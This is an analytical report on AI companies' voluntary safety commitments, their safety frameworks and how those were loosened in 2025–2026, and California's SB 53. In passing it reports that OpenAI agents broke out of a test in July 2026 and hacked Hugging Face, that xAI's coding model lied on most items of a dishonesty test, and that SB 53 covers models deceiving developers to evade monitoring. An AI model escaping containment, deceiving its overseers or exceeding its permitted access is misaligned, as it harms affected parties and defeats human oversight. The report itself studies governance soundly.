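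A breach of the Seoul clause is easier to recognise than a breach of Google's exclusion, which left the company to weigh harm against benefit. Under the Seoul text, each company must set its thresholds in advance, and outsiders should be able to tell whether a model has crossed them. If a developer reported that a model had crossed a threshold and then sold it without the required safeguards, few people would dispute the breach. The developer still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

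Unlike Google in 2018, the Seoul signatories also promised to publish a framework and some account of how they apply it, so outsiders can see more. They can withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company judges for itself what it can withhold, so a developer that trained a dangerous model and kept it in-house might never have to disclose it.

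Neither promise gives anyone the power to impose a penalty. The two governments could criticise a company that broke the commitments it made at Seoul, much as Google's employees could criticise Google in 2018, but the Seoul text provides for no fines and no procedure for expelling a signatory.

The Seoul promise is slightly harder to withdraw than Google's exclusions were. The signatories may change their approach, but they promised to explain changes publicly, so a company that quietly deletes a threshold breaks that promise. The breach has very little consequence for the company, but it gives critics a specific violation to cite.

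### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage in the original text. The promise about model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Assessing 16 companies on every indicator took 480 judgements.

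Two of the researchers made every judgement independently, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company got a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met, and nothing where the researchers found no adequate evidence. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording.

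OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% on the journal's website and as 53% or 54% in different versions of the paper.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
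| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for finding weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

The figure for weight security comes from the paper's abstract, which says 11 companies scored zero. In one version of the paper, a chart shows Palantir meeting all three indicators, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. The watermark score is inflated because eight of the companies made no audio or image models and got full marks by default. Without their 32 points, the overall average would fall from about 53% to about 50%.

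On the individual indicators, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway, but only five reported their safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. Every company got the point for belonging to a forum where members could share information, because all had joined the same government consortium.

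These scores may understate what companies did. Apart from the promise of public reports, the commitments did not require companies to disclose how they had complied. A company might protect its weights well and have good reasons not to describe how, so the 17% reflects how little companies disclosed about their security and is a poor guide to how secure the weights were. Some signatories also built few models of their own, so the promise to protect weights had little relevance to them.

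Other scores may be generous because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The companies sometimes judged themselves more generously than the researchers did. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for rewarding people who reported security flaws but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

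The study can't show that the commitments changed companies' behaviour. A company that was already preparing a safety report in July 2023 would get the same point as one that wrote it because of the White House commitments. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. Membership might have raised their scores, or companies that already did this work might have been more likely to join.

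A comparison like King and Lenox's study of chemical plants would be difficult here, because most leading American developers signed the commitments and there is no complete public record of what they were doing beforehand.

### The Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a framework provides better evidence of cause and effect, because it had a deadline. In September 2024 only four companies had a framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By November 2025 at least 12 did, and over half of those had announced theirs during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Several frameworks came out in the days before the Paris summit. That timing is hard to explain without the promise made at Seoul, although the deadline may have produced documents without changing how companies worked.

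METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* kept track of who had published what. The table combines its lists from 2025 and covers all 20 signatories.

| What the company had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework by about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| A draft by about the deadline, and a fuller version in August 2025 | xAI |
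| A framework, but late | Nvidia |
| A related document that was not a framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the 20 signatories therefore more or less kept their promises on time. Nvidia, 01.AI and Minimax joined after the summit and may have had less time than the others. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) did not list the late signatories until 7 February 2025, a few days before the deadline.

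A company could publish a framework without meeting the rest of the Seoul commitments. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported on 19 February that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met the promise. This standard was strict enough that Meta, which had published a fairly detailed framework, fell short along with Mistral, which had published none.

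xAI's record comes closest to what the critics of 2020 would have expected. The February draft of its framework consisted largely of placeholders, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The company then missed its own 10 May deadline for a final version (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025).

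The draft had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. xAI (2025) published the fuller version on 20 August without those thresholds. The new text described other numerical thresholds, but as ones that the company "may utilize". Because the earlier document was only a draft, releasing Grok 4 did not break an adopted rule. Still, outsiders could compare the two versions and see that xAI had removed the thresholds after its own model exceeded them.

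### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google published its framework well before the deadline, but it drew criticism for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card on 25 March 2025. A model card describes a model's abilities and safety tests. In early April, Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

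Google published a six-page model card on 16 April. The card didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, and several specialists told TechCrunch that it contained too little information to judge the model's safety. Google published more detail at the end of the month.

The argument resumed in August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. Google told TIME that it was honouring its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous safety checks, some of them by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and other outside testers.

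Google has a reasonable defence based on the wording of the commitments. The Seoul text requires companies to be publicly transparent about how they apply their frameworks, but it doesn't require a report on every model or set a deadline for one. The White House commitment to report on "all new significant model public releases" is more directly relevant, but it doesn't set a deadline either. A report published three weeks after launch may therefore be unhelpful without breaching either commitment.

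Google's description of the release as "experimental" is less convincing, because members of the public were already using the model and the label wouldn't have deterred anyone who wanted to misuse it. A report published weeks later also comes too late for anyone who might have objected to the launch.

Journalists could at least see from the first day that the report was missing and ask about it. Google published a card within about two weeks of their first stories. It had said it would do so anyway, so the criticism may have affected only the timing or the amount of detail.

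### Grades for the frameworks

Checking whether a company has published a framework is much easier than judging what the framework commits it to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. A framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that it didn't mention the subject.

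Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, followed by Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%.

These figures sound worse than they are, because the researchers chose an aspirational standard based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. It may be better to compare each company with what other AI companies already promise. A company that copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion from its rivals would score 54%, three times the median. In governance it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Copying governance provisions needs no new science, so the shortfall there is harder to excuse.

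Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

Several companies also measured their models' risk relative to that of competitors' models. This makes sense for a company that worries its restraint might achieve little if a more reckless rival goes ahead. But if every company may release a model as risky as the riskiest on the market, one company's lapse lowers the standard for all of them.

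Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks during revisions without a clear justification, although the Seoul signatories had agreed to explain such changes. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, which had ranked highest.

The grades measure only whether a promise appears in the text, so a company could score well by promising a badly designed test or by making promises it never keeps. A company with careful staff and a short document would score poorly. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which may have influenced G42's third place, although the researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores.

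Other graders ranked some companies quite differently. AI Lab Watch, a site that scores developers on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, and its July 2025 edition gave no company a grade above C+. Both of these assessments cover a wider range of evidence, such as safety research and model cards. Meta did better when graded only on what it had promised in its framework.

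### More to check than in 2018

METR and Wang and colleagues could read the companies' promises, look for the promised documents and name the companies that had not produced them. This method would not have worked for a principle such as "be socially beneficial", and most accounts of the ethics principles rely on company interviews or disaffected employees.

The results also vary more between companies than the critics' most pessimistic arguments suggest. Signing required little of companies, as the critics predicted, and some then did almost nothing that outsiders could see. But OpenAI and Anthropic could document at least 24 of the 30 things that Wang and colleagues looked for. King and Lenox's work on the chemical industry suggests that the two companies' prominence may be part of the reason.

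Public reports scored 64% and model weight security 17%, but the researchers counted only what companies had disclosed. The scores therefore can't establish that companies kept the promises outsiders could check and neglected the others. That would require an independent inspection of the security itself, and neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text gave anyone the right to conduct one.

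Even obvious failures had no formal consequence. Ten months after the Seoul deadline, six signatories still had no framework, and the commitments included no penalty that the British and South Korean governments could impose.

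## Safety frameworks applied and rewritten, 2025 to mid-2026

A safety framework has little effect on products until a model approaches one of the framework's capability thresholds, which started to happen in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards to new models because they could no longer show that the models fell below a threshold. Over the same period, both also loosened their commitments for higher thresholds.

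### Four releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In one of Anthropic's trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a bioweapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but didn't claim that it had.

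The company added classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers and block dangerous ones. It also tightened security for the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. In a test earlier that year, a version of the classifiers had cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while adding about 24% to the cost of running the model. Classifiers also block some harmless requests, so customers with legitimate work had to ask for exemptions. In a post about its revised policy, Anthropic (2026) called the overall costs "reasonable".

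OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. A model met its "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could give such help but would treat it as High. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitored conversations about biology. Outsiders can't easily measure the downsides of these precautions, though the model probably refused some biologists' legitimate questions.

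In February 2026 OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks, also as a precaution. A model reaches that level if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit serious vulnerabilities by itself. OpenAI diverted suspicious requests to a less capable model and asked security professionals to verify their identity for fuller access. These measures inconvenienced some paying customers, but OpenAI still sold the model.

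Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale and gave access to about forty companies. The company reported that the model could find thousands of unfixed flaws in all the leading operating systems and browsers. While the restriction lasted, Anthropic gave up ordinary sales of its most capable model. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical newsletter article, an unauthorised group still reached the model on the day of the announcement, through a contractor's access to an outside vendor's system.

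### Would the companies have acted anyway?

The best evidence that a framework changed a company's conduct comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse without something very much like its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Engineers had to build classifiers into the company's products, other staff had to judge requests for exemptions, and cloud companies that resold the models had to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities, but the policy gave them a public goal and gave one executive a reason to sit in on their decisions.

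Karnofsky works for the company, so he may be biased. But in the same essay he argues for replacing much of the old policy, so he had little reason to exaggerate its benefits. He is also unsure whether the work on misuse deserved all the effort it received, and he worries that the policy's emphasis on protecting model weights drew attention away from more routine security.

Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" and now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees capable of stealing the model added little to the risk, because the main danger came from large numbers of people using it without safeguards. That may well be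 right, but outsiders learn less from a company's compliance with a standard when the company relaxed it a week before having to meet it.

The Mythos restriction is the most expensive of the four measures, and no threshold in Anthropic's framework seems to have required it. The thresholds at the time covered known and new types of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research, but not cyberattacks. Companies had also held models back before frameworks existed. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Frameworks therefore aren't necessary for restraint, but they may matter more for the kind of slow, unglamorous work across many departments that Karnofsky describes.

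### Disputes over what the rules required

Companies also interpreted their frameworks in ways that let a product go ahead. Model Republic, which the Midas Project publishes, describes three such cases.

Critics argued that GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating in cybersecurity obliged OpenAI, under its safety framework, to add safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act independently over long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was clear.

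Google had committed to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. If so, the public had been using Gemini 3.1 Pro for a week while Google referred questions to the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro.

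xAI's framework of August 2025 set a limit on dishonesty: a model should not lie more than half the time on a test called MASK. About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. This is the easiest of the three breaches to recognise, because the limit and the result are both numbers. The exception for coding models is also hard to defend, since people let such models take actions on their computers.

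Each company decided what its own rules meant, because no outside body had the power to interpret them. Such a body could have settled each dispute before release.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI had already rewritten its framework in April 2025. In the December 2023 original, it promised to deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. In the new version, it promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks.

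OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. For example, if a rival sold a model that would help anybody make a virus, OpenAI could relax its own filters on the grounds that an attacker could use the rival's model instead. OpenAI said it would confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit OpenAI's discretion, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

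Google DeepMind and Meta had used similar reasoning two months earlier. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's thresholds that month applied to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than those already available might not meet them. But not every revision loosened a framework. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

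### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic kept a stricter promise for longer. In its changelog, it described its October 2024 policy as maintaining a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Karnofsky points out that the company had always reserved the right to change the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. But readers could easily take the policy as a promise to stop even if no other developer did, and he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

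On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its old policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The table compares the two.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic does not train or deploy the model | Anthropic explains why the benefits justify the risk, and promises to delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
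| Safeguards for the most dangerous models | Requirements for Anthropic, mostly still undefined | Recommendations for the whole industry, plus a less demanding plan for Anthropic |
| Plans for improvement | No regular public roadmap | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones |
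| Outside review | Some input from outside experts | Public review of the Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and has major redactions |

The two remaining promises to delay both concern "highly capable" models, which could greatly speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it has done the same.

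Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. That situation is realistic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that only a few months often separate the leading American developers, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In such a race, Anthropic could go ahead if it published its reasoning and described how its safeguards compared with its competitors'. If a decision relied heavily on that comparison, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve it. The trust helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

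Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July 2026, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, a commitment that would be almost impossible to breach because it describes an attitude. Later that month it made a more substantial change, giving the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it promised to disclose every redaction in its public Risk Reports, but it also stopped promising the unredacted version to all regular staff and instead promised it to at least 200 employees.

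The July revision also narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This is a defensible definition of the danger Anthropic has in mind. But its two promises to delay apply only to models that cross this threshold, so narrowing it reduces what the promises cover.

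The roadmap goals are easier to check. In February 2026 Anthropic aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties it had run since April. However, Anthropic graded the result itself, and it had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching.

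### The case for rewriting

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. According to the policy, if a careful developer stops, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

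This argument depends on how much Anthropic's presence at the frontier improves safety, which outsiders can't measure and the company has reason to overestimate. A pause might also do some good even if no rival followed, by slowing the race a little or alarming governments into acting. Karnofsky doubts it would alarm anyone, because the evidence about danger tends to be unclear. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But nine months after activating ASL-3, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended.

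Karnofsky argues that the old pledge distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work, perhaps for years. The safeguards for those thresholds seemed to include protecting model weights from the best-resourced governments, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible". Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models hadn't crossed the thresholds, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

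The company's own announcements support part of this account. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic was therefore making a subjective decision about its own product when it had a great deal to lose. A company might judge more honestly whether its model had crossed a threshold if its promise carried a smaller penalty.

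However, the same problem could be a reason to let someone else decide, such as the "informed outsiders" that King and Lenox recommended for the chemical industry. Anthropic removed most of the consequences of crossing a threshold and still makes the decision itself, although it now promises outside review in some cases.

Some independent observers preferred the change to keeping a policy that Anthropic would probably break. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was more critical but thought that Anthropic showed more integrity by breaking a commitment openly than it would have by silently breaking it later.

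### The case against

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Model Republic recounts. They argued that training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing companies paying for it won't tolerate a safety promise that reduces their returns. In their view, a developer that starts with good intentions therefore has to behave much like one that only wants profit, or it loses the resources to stay at the frontier.

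The events of February 2026 fit the prediction fairly well, but not perfectly. Anthropic kept using the ASL-3 safeguards, even though they were inconvenient and cost money. It dropped the promise it expected to be ruinous, and did so before the promise came due. A more accurate prediction would be that companies keep safety promises unless they expect keeping them to be ruinous. This is less cynical than Hermle and Leicht's version but no more reassuring about the most dangerous models.

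The timing invited suspicion because Anthropic had raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation twelve days earlier and was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so neither event is likely to have been the main cause. But he and other senior staff had a financial interest in the company's growth, which might have made his arguments seem more convincing to them.

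Critics also objected that the pledge was in effect a promise because people had relied on it. In replies to Karnofsky's essay on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. But it is hard to answer the first critic's general point that a company hasn't committed to pausing under certain conditions if it can change those conditions whenever it likes.

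Chris Painter, METR's director, welcomed the new Risk Reports but warned of "frog-boiling", according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Without a fixed line, a company can accept a series of small increases in danger, each of which looks reasonable compared with the last. Risk Reports may help if readers compare each one with a report from two years earlier as well as the one before it.

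### Two developers and a pause

A simple example shows why developers prefer promises that depend on what their rivals do. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous new models, and each can pause to build safeguards or continue without them. They share a market worth $10 billion a year. If they make the same choice, they split it equally, and if only one continues, it takes $9 billion. Each developer that continues also adds to the risk of a disaster, which raises expected losses by $3 billion a year for both companies.

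The table gives the results in billions of dollars a year, with A's result before B's.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| **A continues** | 6, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B pauses, A makes $6 billion a year by continuing and $5 billion by pausing. If B continues, A loses $1 billion a year by continuing and $2 billion by pausing. A is therefore better off continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both continue and each loses $1 billion a year, although each would have made $5 billion if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

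An unconditional promise to pause doesn't help A. B can exploit it by continuing, which leaves A with −2, and A can then do better by breaking the promise. A's own investors and B can foresee this, so they have little reason to believe the promise.

A promise to pause for as long as B verifiably does the same is more credible. B would choose between both pausing, which gives it 5, and both continuing, which gives it −1, so it should pause. A also has a reason to keep its word. If it secretly resumed work, it would gain an extra $1 billion a year only until B found out and resumed too, leaving both back at −1.

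But the conditional promise may never take effect, because if both developers make it and neither has stopped, both can continue without breaking it. They may also lack a reliable way to verify a pause. And B may not believe in the danger. If B puts the expected loss from a disaster at zero, it gets 5 whether both pause or both continue, so A's offer gives it no reason to stop. If B is also behind and hopes to overtake A, it will prefer to continue. Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the industry for a similar reason. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

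Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only if all those with highly capable models have contained the risk, so each extra competitor makes the condition harder to meet. If there are five, and each has an independent 80% chance of containing the risk, the chance that all five do is about 33%. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. Tech Trenches argues more bluntly that such a pledge never has to be kept, because at least one rival will always refuse.

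The example depends on a lone pause being expensive, which may not always be true. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a delay to its next model in November 2026. Investors may value caution or expect a short delay to do little damage, but the shares may also have risen for unrelated reasons.

### The Summer 2026 index

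The Future of Life Institute, which published the Asilomar principles in 2017, grades developers on safety twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Seven outside reviewers graded them on 37 indicators in six areas, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

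The Future of Life Institute graded AI companies on safety in 2026 and gave none of them better than a C+. An A was worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies did worst on existential safety, which concerns their plans for keeping control of AI systems that could threaten humanity's survival.

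The evaluators also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had been "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Three of these four still took the top three places in the ranking. These results are compatible because a company has to make a fairly demanding promise before it can weaken it. A ranking based only on broken or weakened promises would favour companies that never made any.

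The reviewers based the grades mainly on public documents and news reports, supplemented by a survey that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. Three of those four companies failed. They may have done less safety work, or the reviewers may have missed work that the companies kept private. The grades also combine governance, transparency and technical work, so a C+ doesn't mean that a company's models are safe to use.

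The institute is an advocate too. It organised the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Outsiders assign the grades, but the institute's choice of indicators probably reflects its view that the risks are extreme. Readers can confirm without relying on the institute that Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their promises, because both companies published the old and new versions of their frameworks.

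## Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI could loosen their safety frameworks because they didn't need anyone else's approval. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, though they may still rewrite them. The European Commission can now fine developers that neglect safety testing. New York and Illinois have also passed laws, and state attorneys general have begun to use much older laws against deception.

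### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed a different frontier AI bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, a year earlier, and legislators softened the new one to overcome industry resistance, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, and it decided to make the practice compulsory.

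The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up whose model passes the computing threshold therefore has few duties, and a rich company may have none if its models stay below that threshold.

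A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testers, security for model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control.

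The developer must also publish a report by the day it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. This prohibits a late report like Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least for models above the size threshold. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments for models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

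The rules on incidents are weaker. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But most kinds of incident qualify only if they involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, SB 53 did not require a report, according to KQED. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, unless this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes that exception to cover OpenAI's test. That reading is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. Even if the exception did not apply, the state would have to show that the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk.

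SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but not to a journalist. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This rule would have helped in a dispute like Margaret Mitchell's with Google, where the two sides gave different reasons for her departure, although her research job might not have qualified her for protection. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report.

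Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for them, so a customer or campaign group that spots a violation has to persuade the state to act.

### Changing the promise before breaking it

The main weakness of SB 53 is that it holds developers to frameworks they can rewrite. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and can amend it at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, and no official has to approve it. About eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and nothing in the law prevented that.

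A developer's framework might require a model's filters to stop 99% of attacks, when the filters on its new model stop only 90%. On the most natural reading of the law, the developer would comply if it lowered the target to 90% on Monday, released the model on Tuesday and published an honest explanation within the month. If it released the same model on Monday and lowered the target a day later, the danger would be the same, but the developer would have broken the law because the old target still applied on release day.

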